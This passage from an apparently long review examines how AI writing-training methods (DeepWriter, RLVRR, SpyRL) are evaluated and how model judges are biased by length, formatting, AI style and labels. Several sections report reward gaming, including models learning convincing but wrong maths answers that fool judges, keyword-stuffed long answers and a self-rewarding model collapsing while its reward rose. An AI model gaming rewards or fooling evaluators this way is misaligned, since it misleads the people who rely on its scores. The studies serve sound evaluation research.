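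| No literature texts | 88.8 | 81.7 | 85.3 | 69.80 | 70.8 |
| No "Hmm" or "Wait" | 87.0 | 82.3 | 82.8 | 62.04 | 69.3 |
| Unrefined plans | 83.2 | 81.1 | 84.5 | 65.66 | 68.0 |
| No plans or texts for writing | 82.9 | 70.9 | 73.7 | 57.72 | 62.7 |

DeepWriter's most striking result, an 11-point lead over Claude 3.5 on literature, probably reflects the benchmark more than literary skill. Claude 3.5 beat GPT-4o on LongBench-Write and on HelloBench's creative tasks, but trailed it by more than 18 points on WritingBench's literature prompts. The ranking also depends on the benchmark version and the judge. Using the original prompts and the critic, Wu and colleagues found LongWriter slightly ahead of Claude 3.5, by 7.91 to 7.71 out of 10. In the table above, Claude 3.5 leads LongWriter by more than 7 points out of 100, although the two papers may have used different versions of LongWriter.

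Claude 3.5 may have scored low because WritingBench favours completeness. In Liu and colleagues' illustrative revision of the anniversary plan, the average score rises from 6.6 to 9.4, mostly because the revision adds staff numbers, more brands, a backup for the technology and targets for visitor numbers. A model that writes short answers would do badly on criteria like these, however good its sentences were. The DeepWriter paper charts the lengths of the models' answers but doesn't adjust the scores for length.

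Among the ablations, the version with unrefined plans is the closest available control for imitation. It learned from the same prompts and texts as the full model, and the same 32B model wrote its plans. The only difference is that no search refined those plans. Both models had the same chance to copy the style of the texts, so copying can't easily explain the full model's advantage over this version.

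The full model scored 4.9 points higher on literature than the version with unrefined plans, and 3.8 points higher on average across WritingBench, so the search does seem to help. But most of the gain came without it, except on LongBench-Write. Compared with the version that had no writing data, the full model gained 12.85 points on literature, and the version with unrefined plans gained 7.94, or 62% as much. The share was 87% on HelloBench's questions and 78% on its creative tasks, but only 3% on LongBench-Write. Refined plans tend to be longer, which might help a model keep a very long text going. But a version trained on fewer of the longest plans still scored 90.4, so plan length is unlikely to be the whole reason.

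Even the 4.9 points can't be attributed to better planning alone. The search also makes plans longer and more detailed, and gives the 32B model repeated chances to copy wording from the finished text into them. A better control would rewrite each segment the same number of times but choose among the rewrites at random. If training on plans chosen for low perplexity still produced a model that wrote better than this control, the improvement would be due to how the plans were chosen.

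The result for "Hmm" and "Wait" is harder to interpret. Removing them lowered the literature score by 8.5 points, more than skipping the search did, but lowered scores in the other five fields by an average of only 1.4 points. The developers conclude that phrases of this kind teach the flexibility that artistic writing needs. That could be right, but they removed the phrases from the instructions to the 32B model, not from finished plans, so the plans probably changed in other ways too. Without the instructions, the trained model relied heavily on stock phrases such as "first" and "next", and it may have considered fewer alternatives. The drop in literature looks too large to be due to chance in the choice of benchmark prompts, but the paper gives only one score per version, with no repeated training runs to show how much scores vary by chance.

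Removing the texts about literature and ordinary life lowered the literature score by only 0.8 points. The developers take the small losses in every field as a sign that creative texts teach something general. The result is also some evidence against the simplest imitation explanation, because if the model's skill at literature came from imitating stories, having far fewer of them should have hurt the score badly. But the result would make just as much sense if answers to the literature prompts were scored mainly on being complete and well organised, which a model can learn from business reports.

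### How much the texts alone might explain

DeepWriter scored almost 19 points higher than LongWriter on WritingBench, which DeepWriter's developers describe as proof of a "profound advantage" over standard training. But DeepWriter started from Qwen 3 and LongWriter from the older Llama 3.1, so the gap could reflect the quality of the starting model as well as the training method.

Liu and colleagues provide a better comparison, between DeepWriter's method and the ordinary assistant version of Qwen3-8B. DeepWriter led by only 1.3 points on WritingBench.

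| Test | Qwen3-8B | DeepWriter's method |
|---|---|---|
| WritingBench | 71.84 | 73.10 |
| HelloBench | 71.80 | 74.90 |
| Translation: fluency | 8.74 | 9.58 |
| Translation: accuracy | 18.80 | 18.62 |
| Research reports: quality | 5.98 | 6.02 |
| Research reports: key points included | 63.78 | 60.01 |
| Research reports: key points contradicted (lower is better) | 2.62 | 4.89 |

The lower rows are further from DeepWriter's training. Its translations were more fluent but no more accurate, and its reports had about the same quality score but left out more key points and contradicted more of them. We would expect this if the training had improved the writing's style more than its content. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the assistant version of Qwen3-8B had a lot of other training that DeepWriter's starting model lacked, which could explain its better accuracy. It's also unclear whether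 Liu and colleagues tested the released DeepWriter or trained their own copy. Their team includes several of WritingBench's creators and was presenting a competing method.

Conventional SFT can produce large gains on WritingBench without any search for hidden plans. Wu and colleagues trained a 7B Qwen 2.5 model on 24,000 writing examples, and its score rose from 7.43 to 8.46, above GPT-4o's 8.16. They scored the outputs with their own critic model, so some of the increase may reflect the critic's biases.

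The most important comparison missing for DeepWriter is with a model trained on the same texts without the plans. Liu and colleagues ran this control for their own method, in which a model drafts an answer, receives criticism from a judge and revises. Training Qwen3-8B on the final answers alone raised its WritingBench score from 71.84 to 76.70, while training it on the answers and the reasoning raised it to 80.71. The answers alone accounted for 55% of the gain, and the reasoning appears to have contributed the rest. This is encouraging for teaching models to think before they write, but the reasoning in that study came from criticism and revision, not from a search for low perplexity like DeepWriter's.

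In the same paper, however, letting the ordinary Qwen3-8B reason before answering raised its score on AIME 25, a difficult maths competition, from 20.9 to 67.3, but its WritingBench score only from 71.2 to 71.8. Perhaps the model hasn't yet learned to reason usefully about writing, as Liu and colleagues argue, or perhaps WritingBench isn't sensitive to the improvements that reasoning brings.

Human readers could help settle this, but the DeepWriter paper and its appendices include no human evaluation. The paper's chart of "deep thinking" also comes from a model judge, whose instructions list bold text, lists and tables as examples of effective formatting for a top score on clarity. The paper says the chart confirms an improvement in underlying reasoning and not just in surface fluency, but the judge can't confirm that because it reads only the finished answer and rewards its formatting.

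### Controls for a reward built from references

*From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much fuller set of controls. Its method, RLVRR, rewards a model for recovering selected content from a reference answer. GPT-4o-mini wrote the references, so the model learns to recover another model's work, unlike in the usual reconstruction training. The tests also cover general chat rather than stories, but the comparisons are still useful for interpreting DeepWriter's results.

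For each reference, GPT-4o-mini lists the key points, then picks out short keywords for each one, about 15% of the text in all. The content reward compares the order of these keywords in the reference and in the new attempt:

$$r_{\text{content}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{\mathrm{LCS}(K_{\text{ref}}^{m},\,K_{\text{att}}^{m})}{\max(|K_{\text{ref}}^{m}|,\,|K_{\text{att}}^{m}|)}$$

Here $M$ is the number of key points, $K^m$ is the sequence of keywords for key point $m$, and LCS is the length of the longest shared subsequence, as in ROUGE-L. If the reference has "watch, Sunday, pulse" and the attempt has "watch, pulse", the score is 2/3. An attempt that repeats "watch" six times scores 1/6, because the formula divides by the length of the longer sequence. A separate style reward uses small programs to check features such as length and formatting, and the final reward averages the two.

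The table shows average scores on five chat benchmarks for two sizes of Qwen 2.5. Every method used 10,000 prompts except where noted.

| Training | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 | 11.6 |
| Random reward | 11.0 | 12.6 |
| Word overlap with the reference (BLEU) | 23.8 | 31.6 |
| SFT on the references | 26.7 | 36.3 |
| Likelihood of the reference | 27.5 | 36.7 |
| Separate reward model | 28.8 | 37.3 |
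| RLVRR | 31.1 | 39.8 |
| SFT, 100,000 examples | 30.5 | 38.5 |

Random rewards barely helped, so the improvement didn't come from reinforcement learning itself. The word-overlap reward did worse than SFT. The likelihood reward, which is the most similar to DeepWriter's search, beat SFT by less than a point, much like the long-answer results in Kwiatkowski and colleagues' experiment.

With the same number of prompts, RLVRR beat SFT by 4.4 points for the 3B model and 3.5 points for the 7B model. SFT still accounted for 80% of RLVRR's gain at 3B and 88% at 7B.

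In another control, the researchers replaced the chosen keywords with a random 15% of the reference's words, excluding common ones like "the". The 3B model's score fell from 31.1 to 27.0, close to plain SFT. Both rewards encourage overlap with the reference, so RLVRR's advantage seems to come from overlap in the important content. When the reward counted how many keywords appeared, regardless of order, the score fell to 17.8 because the model learned to write very long answers that mentioned as many keywords as possible.

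Model judges still produced several of these scores, and they may rate answers higher if they resemble GPT-4o-mini's. IFEval, one of the five benchmarks, instead uses programs to check whether answers follow explicit instructions. On IFEval, the 3B model scored 37.7 with RLVRR and 31.8 with SFT. When Jiang and colleagues removed the style reward, RLVRR still scored 36.6. These scores don't depend on a judge's taste, but they measure how well the model follows instructions, which isn't the same as writing well.

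### Checking a benchmark gain with human readers

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) compared model judges with human judges on story writing. Its method uses no reference texts, so it isn't reconstruction training. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model writes several stories for a prompt, and a frozen copy of that model compares them in pairs on one quality, such as plot coherence. Every 100 training steps, the researchers add another quality, which then counts for half of the reward. They hoped a changing target would be harder for the model to exploit.

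On Creative Writing v3, they used three judges instead of one:

| Judge | Rubric score, before → after | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45.4 → 50.1 | 69.3% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 40.8 → 40.0 | 59.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 51.2 → 58.1 | 65.4% |

Claude 4.5 Opus, as judge, gave the model slightly lower rubric scores after training, but it preferred the trained model's stories in most direct comparisons. The rubric scores alone would have shown no improvement with this judge. DeepWriter's scores all come from this kind of absolute grading.

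The researchers also found that improving one quality can make the whole story worse. When they trained models on a single quality for 200 steps, the win rate on that quality kept rising, but the win rate for the overall story peaked at around step 100 and then fell. Averaging five criteria, as WritingBench does, is less vulnerable to this problem than using one, but a high average still doesn't guarantee that the writing is good.

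Three professional annotators then each compared 500 pairs of stories, in random order. They preferred the trained model's stories 70.5% of the time, with a margin of error of about 4 points. All three agreed on 70.8% of the pairs. If each had chosen independently with the same overall preference, all three would have agreed on about 38%. Assuming no ties, their agreement corresponds to a Fleiss' kappa of roughly 0.53, compared with 0.21 in Gurung and Lapata's study. The annotators seem to have been responding to differences that other readers could also see.

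The human result makes it unlikely that the training merely exploited the preferences of model judges. Imitation of a corpus isn't a plausible explanation either, because the training used no corpus. But the result can't show that the changing target was responsible, because the annotators compared the trained model only with its starting point, not with a model trained on a fixed rubric. GPT-5.2 also preferred the fixed-rubric model to the starting point, 61.1% of the time. For DeepWriter, a human study of this size would be most useful if readers compared the full model with one trained on the same texts without plans, since a comparison with the untrained model would mostly confirm that SFT on decent writing helps.

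## Model judges: do they reward writing that resembles what they know?

Model judges produced all of DeepWriter's scores, so those scores are only as reliable as the judges. If a judge prefers writing that resembles text it already knows, a model can raise its score by imitating that text. Several studies have looked for such biases, and so far there is little sign that training makes judges prefer predictable writing for its own sake. Their preferences for AI-written stories, formatting and sometimes length look like bigger problems. Judges also disagree with readers fairly often about which of two texts is better.

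### Four biases that are easy to confuse

A model judge might give higher scores to text that is close to a reference it is given, predictable to the judge, typical of AI models in style, long, or heavily formatted. Any of these biases could make a gain from reconstruction training look bigger or smaller than it is.

| What the judge favours | Inflates a gain if | Hides a gain if |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to a visible reference | the model copies the original's wording or events | the model finds a good solution that the original doesn't use |
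| Predictable text | training makes the prose more conventional | training makes the prose less like what the judge expects |
| Typical AI style | the reference texts are machine-written | human reference texts pull the model away from that style |
| Length or formatting | training makes answers longer or adds headings | training on fiction removes headings and lists |

The letter version of Maud's reveal could benefit from closeness to a reference only if the judge could see the author's chapter. Predictability and AI style overlap more, because models can usually predict other models' writing easily. But "once upon a time" is highly predictable and much older than chatbots, and phrases a new chatbot uses often might well be hard for an older judge to predict.

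If a judge scores AI style more highly, the effect on measured improvement depends on the training corpus. Training a model on human novels should move its prose away from that style, so the judge would understate any improvement. DeepWriter learned partly from machine-written answers, so the judge could overstate its improvement.

### Two model families as writers

In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Arman Nik Khah and Arvin Bahreini asked whether the training that makes a model's writing more predictable also teaches the model, as a judge, to prefer predictable writing. They followed two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Both families start with a base model, trained only to predict text, then go through SFT and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the better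 one. OLMo-2 has a final stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

Each of the seven versions wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts, including one about the last phone call ever made. Nik Khah and Bahreini then calculated another model's average surprise per token on the stories, which is the natural logarithm of perplexity. A lower score means a more predictable story. They gave this model the writing prompt first, because opening words are hard to predict without context, which makes short texts look unusual. Without the prompt, a one-word "story", "Silence", scored 6.2, compared with about 2 for a typical story.

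To avoid having models score their own family's stories, each family's base model scored the other family's. The perplexity of Zephyr's stories fell from about 8.2 for the base model to 4.9 after SFT, and that of OLMo-2's stories fell from 6.8 to 5.7. Later stages hardly changed these figures. But when each family's fully trained model scored its own family's stories, they were more predictable after SFT and more so after DPO, on all ten prompts. This is partly circular, because a model predicts its own stories well, but OLMo-2's middle stages show the same trend without that problem.

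If SFT makes writing more predictable and model judges favor predictable writing, their scores will overrate an SFT control and understate what reconstruction training adds. But these models were trained on assistant-style answers, and SFT on novels could have a different effect.

### The same models as judges

Nik Khah and Bahreini showed each version two stories by the other family and asked which was better. They compared the probabilities that the model gave to "A" and "B" as the next token, rather than asking for a written answer, because base models can't reliably follow instructions. They then averaged the results over both orders of the stories.

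Each judge compared 200 pairs. A regression then estimated how far its choice depended on predictability when length was held constant:

$$p_x = a + b\,(s_x - s_y) + c\,(\log \ell_x - \log \ell_y)$$

Here $p_x$ is the probability of choosing story $x$ over story $y$, $s$ is the surprise score and $\ell$ is the length. A negative $b$ means the judge tends to choose the more predictable story. If $b$ is −0.06 and two equally long stories differ by 0.5 in surprise, being more predictable raises a story's probability of being chosen by 3 percentage points.

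A slope is meaningless if the judge can't tell good writing from nonsense, so the researchers also paired intact stories with copies whose words they had shuffled. A judge passed if it preferred the intact story at least 80% of the time.

| Judge | Slope $b$, asked which is "better" | Chose intact story as "better" | Chose intact story as "more creative" |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 base | −0.057 | 100% | 95% |
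| OLMo-2 after SFT | −0.048 | 97% | 47% |
| OLMo-2 after DPO | −0.064 | 98% | 47% |
| OLMo-2 final | −0.069 | 98% | 48% |
| Zephyr base | +0.024 | 97% | 88% |
| Zephyr after SFT | +0.023 | 88% | 13% |
| Zephyr after DPO | +0.076 | 98% | 40% |

OLMo-2's judges, including the base model, slightly favoured predictable stories. On an average pair, where the stories differed by 0.40 in surprise, the base model favoured the more predictable one by about 2.3 percentage points and the final model by about 2.8. Zephyr's judges favoured less predictable stories, if they had any preference. The data are compatible with some growth in the preference for predictable stories, but probably no more than about 2.7 points on an average pair or 5 points on the pairs with the widest gaps in surprise.

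Length mattered more. When judges were asked which story was better, doubling a story's length raised its chance of winning by about 5 percentage points with Zephyr's base model as the judge and 12 with its final model, while OLMo-2's judges came to favour shorter stories. No judge reliably detected when a story answered the wrong prompt, with accuracy between 50% and 70%.

### When "creative" stops working

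Every trained judge failed the scrambled-story check when asked which story was more creative. Most chose "A" whichever story came first. Zephyr after SFT preferred the scrambled story 87% of the time, and it gave almost all of its probability to the two answer letters, so it wasn't failing to answer. Nik Khah and Bahreini suggest that it treated "creative" as "unusual", regardless of quality.

Changing the format of the question didn't help, but replacing "creative" with "better" did. The main test mistakenly used "more better", but two of the trained judges also passed with the grammar corrected. A benchmark that asks a small judge about creativity could therefore reward incoherence. This doesn't show that large judges have the same problem, but the same check is easy to run on them.

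### What the experiment leaves open

The evidence comes from only ten prompts and two families of small models, and with so few prompts the statistical limits are less trustworthy than they look. Generation stopped after 220 tokens, so some stories ended mid-sentence.

A more basic problem is that each pair compared stories from two different training stages, and stories from later stages were mostly more predictable. A judge might favor later-stage stories for their polish but disfavor them for their predictability, and the two effects could cancel out. When the researchers added the difference in stage to the regression, some slopes changed sign, so they don't claim that any judge favors predictable or unpredictable stories. They claim only that they didn't detect the predicted growth.

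The researchers tried to make pairs of stories from a single model that differed only in predictability. Asking the model for an improbable story did not make its stories less predictable. Making its word choices more random did, but one of the resulting stories described a river as missing from a map that had just shown it. The researchers then read eight pairs without knowing how each story had been made, and in six they preferred the more predictable story. A judge may therefore sometimes prefer predictable writing only because the alternative makes less sense.

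### Why judges can still favour AI stories

In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) found that a larger judge, Llama 3.3 70B, clearly preferred AI writing. They took 100 stories from a Reddit writing forum and 100 from five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Human readers and the judge rated the stories from 1 to 5 on 11 qualities without being told who wrote them. The judge gave the AI stories significantly higher scores on all 11 qualities, while the human readers did so only on authenticity and elaboration.

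Counting significant results exaggerates the disagreement between the judge and the readers. On creativity, the AI stories led by 0.10 points with the judge and 0.11 with the readers. Only the judge's lead was significant, because it gave nearly every story a 5 and so its scores varied very little. But on most other qualities, the judge favoured AI stories more than the readers did. On novelty, the AI stories led by 0.70 points with the judge and 0.15 with the readers. On surprise, the readers rated the human stories slightly higher.

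The readers and the judge also may not have seen the same texts. Readers could read every story in Italian or English, and about 91% of them were native Italian speakers. Gemini had translated the human stories into Italian, which may have made them sound more like AI writing. Llama wrote none of the AI stories, so its preference wasn't for its own work. It may have responded to AI style, or just to the AI stories sounding professional and having fewer mistakes than those by amateurs on Reddit.

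Rewriting the same content in different styles gives better evidence about whether style itself affects a judge's score. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) started with 600 scientific ideas from conference papers. A model rewrote each idea in several styles, such as wordy, overconfident or visionary, and produced versions with weaker or stronger content. On average, four general-purpose judges scored a plainly written strong idea above a weak idea written in persuasive language only 55% of the time.

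Equal scores counted as failures, so this isn't quite the same as guessing. The average covers a wide range, from about 90% for Qwen3.5-4B to 12% for Llama 3.1 8B. Telling the judges to consider the influence of style before scoring raised the average only to 57%.

Formatting has a similar effect on general chat answers. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) showed model judges the same content as plain prose and in Markdown, which adds headings, bold text and lists. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no preference, the preference for Markdown was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4. It was only 0.10 for GPT-4o, which Wang and colleagues used to judge SpyRL's writing. On 30 pairs, two human annotators chose the formatted version 57% of the time, while four of the five model judges chose it between 73% and 97% of the time. Length had a less consistent effect. Llama 3.3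 favoured padded answers, while Claude slightly favoured concise ones. Formatting is unlikely to decide comparisons between short stories, but it could easily affect how judges rate WritingBench's business documents.

These results can all be true. Nik Khah and Bahreini measured whether training changed a judge's preference among AI stories, so a judge that strongly favoured AI writing from the start might have shown no change. A judge could also favour AI stories mainly for their completeness or clean grammar rather than their predictability. The styles that Ji and colleagues tested, such as overconfidence, needn't be more predictable either.

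The correlations in Tutone and colleagues' data fit this explanation. Across all the stories, the judge gave higher scores to those with lower perplexity. Among the AI stories alone, the relationship was very weak and reversed, but the judge gave so many of them top marks that their scores varied little. Human readers also gave slightly higher scores to more predictable stories, perhaps because clumsy writing is hard to predict. But a 70-billion-parameter judge may behave differently from a 7-billion-parameter one, and nobody has repeated the stage-by-stage experiment on larger models.

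### How often judges agree with people

Two benchmarks test judges on pairs of texts with known human preferences. In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) used 2,480 pairs of human-written stories from Reddit and counted the story with more upvotes as the better one. They kept only pairs with a clear difference in votes, and removed pairs until the longer story won about half the time. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) built WritingPreferenceBench from 1,800 pairs of AI-written texts in English and Chinese. They removed texts with serious grammatical or factual errors, then had trained annotators score the rest.

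| | LitBench | WritingPreferenceBench |
|---|---|---|
| Average judge without special training | 67% | 54% |
| Best judge without special training | 73% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 69% (Doubao 1.5 Pro, English) |
| Best judge trained on preferences | 78% | 82% (English) |

Guessing would score 50%. These judges date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may do better. Fein and colleagues also chose the best of several sets of instructions for each family of judges, and some of the instructions were to predict Reddit votes, which probably helped.

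The 82% comes from a single model that reasons before giving a score. Two similar models reached only 57% and 63% in English, so it's too early to conclude that reasoning makes a model a good judge of writing. On LitBench, adding reasoning to a trained judge lowered its accuracy to 72%.

Ying and colleagues describe their pairs as matched for length, but in English the preferred texts averaged 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840. Very long texts account for part of this gap, since the medians were 962 and 792. A judge that favoured longer texts should have had an advantage, which makes the average of 54% even less impressive. On English scripts, 13 of the 14 untrained judges chose the annotators' preferred text less than half the time, although the percentages imply that there were only 23 pairs.

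Even random errors make improvements harder to detect. If a judge agrees with readers on a fraction $q$ of pairs, and its errors don't favour either system, a true win rate $w$ shows up as a smaller margin:

$$w_{\text{observed}} - 0.5 = (2q - 1)(w - 0.5)$$

Suppose readers would prefer a trained model's stories 65% of the time. The measured win rate would be about 57% with a judge that is 73% accurate, and about 51% with one that is 54% accurate. By the calculation used earlier for human readers, detecting the improvement would take 85 pairs with readers, about 400 with the better judge and roughly 14,000 with the worse one. More pairs can compensate for random errors, but not for errors that consistently favour one system's style.

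A judge's accuracy on human stories is also a poor predictor of its accuracy on AI stories, which experiments on reconstruction training need to compare. Fein and colleagues had GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, then used one of their trained judges to pick the best and worst. People preferred the story it picked as best to the one it picked as worst only 56.4% of the time. Their best trained judge was also tested on five other sets of pairs, mostly edited or AI-written text. It scored between 47% and 54% on four of them and 67% on the fifth.

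### Judges that see a reference

Some judges see the original text, as in *Aligning Autoresearch*. This could help a judge notice what an attempt lacks, but it could also lead the judge to reward resemblance to the original rather than quality. None of the studies described here measures how much seeing the original affects a judge's assessment of stories.

In the closest evidence, which is discouraging, a judge that could see the real line made Gandhi and colleagues' dialogue model worse. Labels can also influence a judge. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) tested GPT-4o on 100 pairs of stories from LitBench. GPT-4o chose the first story 78% of the time when it was labeled as human-written and the second as AI-written, but 62% of the time when the labels were swapped. It never mentioned the labels in its explanations. Telling a judge which text is the human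 original might therefore make the judge favor that text.

An experimenter could measure the effect directly by having the same judge compare the same pairs with no reference, with the author's chapter, and with an equally good chapter by a different author. If the judge's verdicts shifted towards the text that more closely resembled whichever chapter it was given, the judge would be rewarding resemblance.

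Using another judge as the standard of quality creates a different problem. In seven of eight comparisons in Raychev and colleagues' experiment, small judges that answered immediately produced higher-rated story-writing models than judges that reasoned first. But the 32-billion-parameter judge that rated the models also answered immediately, belonged to the same model family and had provided the small judges' training labels.

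The researchers warn that part of the advantage may come from shared preferences rather than better writing. They haven't tested this, but when another judge compared outputs in two of the settings, it preferred the apparent winners in only 42 of 80 comparisons. That is too few comparisons to settle the question, and this judge came from the same family.

### Why committing to an answer works for maths but not for stories

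In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter model answer grade-school maths problems with most of its reasoning suppressed, then judge its own answers without seeing the solutions. Training rewarded answers that passed. The share that passed rose from 72% to 94%, while only about 20% were correct. Zhou also found an effective remedy for judges that mistake plausible maths answers for correct ones.

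A judge told to solve the problem itself still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing, with the other answer still visible, it accepted only 1.2%. A judge that reaches its own answer independently will accept a wrong answer only if it has made the same mistake, so its rate of false acceptances can't exceed its own error rate. That error rate was about 7% when it solved these problems without seeing another answer.

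The method relies on correct answers matching each other. A judge's own ending to Maud's mystery would differ from every other ending, good or bad. Comparing the endings for similarity instead would reward writers for resembling the judge, which is the bias the check is supposed to remove.

As a partial substitute, the judge could list the planted clues, or fix its criteria, before it reads either ending. It should then catch the confession letter that no earlier chapter has mentioned, but this step can't help it decide whether a consistent ending is exciting. Zhou leaves criteria of this kind for open-ended work to future research.

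### Checks for a judged comparison

Presenting every pair in both orders takes little effort and is worth doing even if a judge seems unbiased. Soumik found almost no preference for either position in five large judges, but that test used identical answers and allowed ties, so it could miss an effect on close decisions between different texts. In the experiment on OLMo-2 and Zephyr, some small judges' preference for one position grew substantially with training. The usual rule is to count a pair as a tie if the judge changes its choice when the order changes. The experimenter should also remove authors' names, dates and other labels, and strip formatting unless it is part of the task.

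To control for length, an experimenter can compare only texts of similar length, or balance the pairs so that each system's text is the longer one equally often. When Fein and colleagues built training data without this control, the resulting judge chose the longer story in most cases. The experimenter can also test the judge on pairs with a known answer, because a judge that fails those shouldn't be trusted to rank two competent endings. Besides scrambled stories, the worse text in these pairs could be a story written for another prompt, or a mystery with an essential clue removed.

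To separate style from content, the judge can compare two texts, then compare them again after an editor or another model has rewritten both in neutral prose, as with the two versions of Maud's reveal. The best pair would be one text from the trained model and one from its SFT control.

Ji and colleagues use plain rewrites to measure bias and don't test whether judging the rewrites gives better verdicts. In their human check of 40 plain versions, 95% preserved the scientific content. Rewrites of fiction will probably be less faithful, so people who don't know which system wrote the originals should check a sample to confirm that the rewriter hasn't repaired a plot hole or deleted a clue.

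The comparison also needs a judge from a different model family than the writer, the rewriter and any judge used in training. This is only partial protection, because wrong answers that Zhou's model learned to make convincing also fooled judges from other families. A panel of judges from three families still unanimously accepted 55% of them.

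## SpyRL: blinded rankings and a test on untrained tasks

If model judges are biased, one response is to keep them out of training. In July 2026, Wang and colleagues published SpyRL, a game in which copies of a model write from the same prompt and then vote on one another's work. Blinded readers clearly preferred the trained model's writing to the original model's. Most of the gain disappeared when the researchers tested each trained model on kinds of work it hadn't trained on.

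### One round of the game

Five copies of a model receive a prompt from WritingPrompts, a collection taken from a Reddit forum. Four, the civilians, see the whole prompt. The fifth, the spy, sees it with a continuous stretch of 20% blanked out. Each player writes a story of 300 to 500 words. All five then read the stories and vote for the player they think was the spy, or abstain.

Suppose the prompt is this:

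> At a country house, Maud proves the doctor lied about Monday because his watch had stopped running on Sunday evening.

The spy's copy lacks the words "had stopped running on", so the spy guesses and writes about a thief who takes the watch on Sunday evening. The civilians all write about a stopped watch, one of them in very plain prose. Three players vote for the spy and two for the civilian who wrote plainly.

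A voter earns 1 for naming the spy and 0 otherwise. The writers' rewards depend on the number of votes each story attracts. The spy loses the difference between its own votes and the civilians' average, multiplied by a constant, and the civilians share that amount equally. Each civilian then gains or loses according to how far its own votes fall below or above the civilians' average, multiplied by another constant. The civilians here average half a vote, so if both constants are 1, the rewards are:

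| Player | Votes | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Spy | 3 | −2.5 |
| Plain civilian | 2 | 0.625 − 1.5 = −0.875 |
| Each other civilian | 0 | 0.625 + 0.5 = 1.125 |

The five rewards add up to zero. The same formula appears in *Vision-Zero* (2025), an earlier spy game by some of the same researchers for models that read images.

Because the spy is at a disadvantage, the program compares each reward with a running average for that role. If spies usually score −3, a score of −2.5 counts as a success, and training makes that story more likely. In a version of the game for maths, leaving out this correction lowered the average score on seven reasoning benchmarks from 50.4 to 37.5, below the untrained model's 41.4.

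The program also trains voters and writers in turn. It trains the voters until about 90% of their votes are right, then trains the writers until about 40% of the votes are wrong. When Wang and colleagues trained both at once on maths, the model ended up worse than it started, probably because untrained voters gave the writers misleading rewards.

Like other reconstruction training, the game withholds information, but it never rewards the model for recovering a human story. The model doesn't have to make an author's text more predictable, as Gurung and Lapata's planner did, or learn finished texts word by word, as DeepWriter did. If its stories improve, closer imitation of human writing is therefore an unlikely explanation. The model may have developed better judgment, or it may have learned to write what its voters prefer.

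### Whether the voters are judges

According to the SpyRL model card, the developers trained the model with no human annotation, reward model or "LLM judge". This is accurate for the voters' rewards, because the program can check every vote against the spy's known identity. It fits the writers' rewards less well, because they depend on which stories other language models flag as suspicious. The paper's pseudocode labels them "non-verifiable rewards made by detectors".

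The voters also have instructions to look for a story that is off theme, shallow, badly constructed, generic or inconsistent with the others. The paper's diagram of the game includes the question of whether a story is sufficiently creative. A model judge on a writing benchmark might use much the same criteria.

This matters most for the civilians. All four saw the same prompt, so their rewards differ only when someone votes for the wrong player, and they can learn by comparison with one another only from those mistaken votes. In the example, the plain civilian scored two points less than the others even though it had the same information. If all five players had correctly named the spy, every civilian would have received 1.25, and the round would have provided no evidence about which of their stories was best.

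Those mistakes could still reflect the quality of the stories, since a careless story may look as if its writer missed part of the prompt. They could also reflect a taste for atmosphere, and voters with that taste might well suspect the letter version of Maud's reveal less than the watch version.

SpyRL has some protection against this because its voters have to identify the spy correctly. A voter gains nothing from preferring ornate prose if the spy writes ornately too, so training should weaken preferences that don't help to find the spy. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic rewards, explains why such a check is useful. When a model produces its own reward without an external check, errors that a check would have exposed become systematic. In one experiment covered by the review, a model trained on its own majority vote fell from 44.0% accuracy to 2.4% while its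 training reward rose.

How well the anchor works depends on how much of the prompt the spy is missing, and the paper is inconsistent about this. The main text and the model card both describe a 20% mask, but the instructions printed in the appendix tell players that the spy saw no prompt. Voters could usually identify a spy with no prompt by its story's subject, so they would have little reason to consider craft. If the spy were missing only four words, its story might still fit the theme, and voters would then have to rely on the other criteria, which are mostly about quality.

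Wang and colleagues tested how much the missing information contributes in maths by removing the spy. Accuracy on Math500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 68.2% to 79.5% with the full game and to 71.6% without a spy, so the spy seems to be responsible for most of the gain. But a maths solution can contain an outright error for voters to find. The paper reports no such test for stories, where voting on quality alone might do nearly as well.

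### Votes and GPT-4o's rankings

To check that votes reflect quality, Wang and colleagues played 100 games with story prompts and had GPT-4o rank the five stories in each, with 1 as the best. Stories with no votes had an average rank of 2.53, those with one vote 3.14, and those with eight votes 4.80. (Eight votes is more than five players can cast once each, so the researchers presumably collected several votes per player.)

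Votes and rank are related, but only roughly. Between two votes and six, the average rank stayed between 3.70 and 4.00 and didn't steadily worsen. The pattern was more regular on summaries of government reports, where the average rose from 2.50 for no votes to 5.00 for eight. That makes sense, because a summary that leaves out a fifth of a report has an identifiable fault.

The check also pools spies with civilians. A spy's story should attract more votes and is probably worse, because the spy was missing part of the prompt. That alone could produce much of the correlation, even if votes among the civilians were random. A correlation among civilians only would be much more informative, since those are the votes through which a model's preferences could affect training. Even then, agreement with GPT-4o might just mean that both models favor the same kind of story.

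### What the readers preferred

The readers' rankings are stronger evidence. Ten PhD students ranked four anonymous responses to each of 400 prompts, half from WritingPrompts and half from WritingBench, one of the benchmarks used for DeepWriter. One response came from the original Qwen3-4B, and the other three came from versions trained with SpyRL, R-Zero and Absolute Zero. In R-Zero and Absolute Zero, a model sets itself problems and solves them.

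The table shows how often the SpyRL model beat the untrained one.

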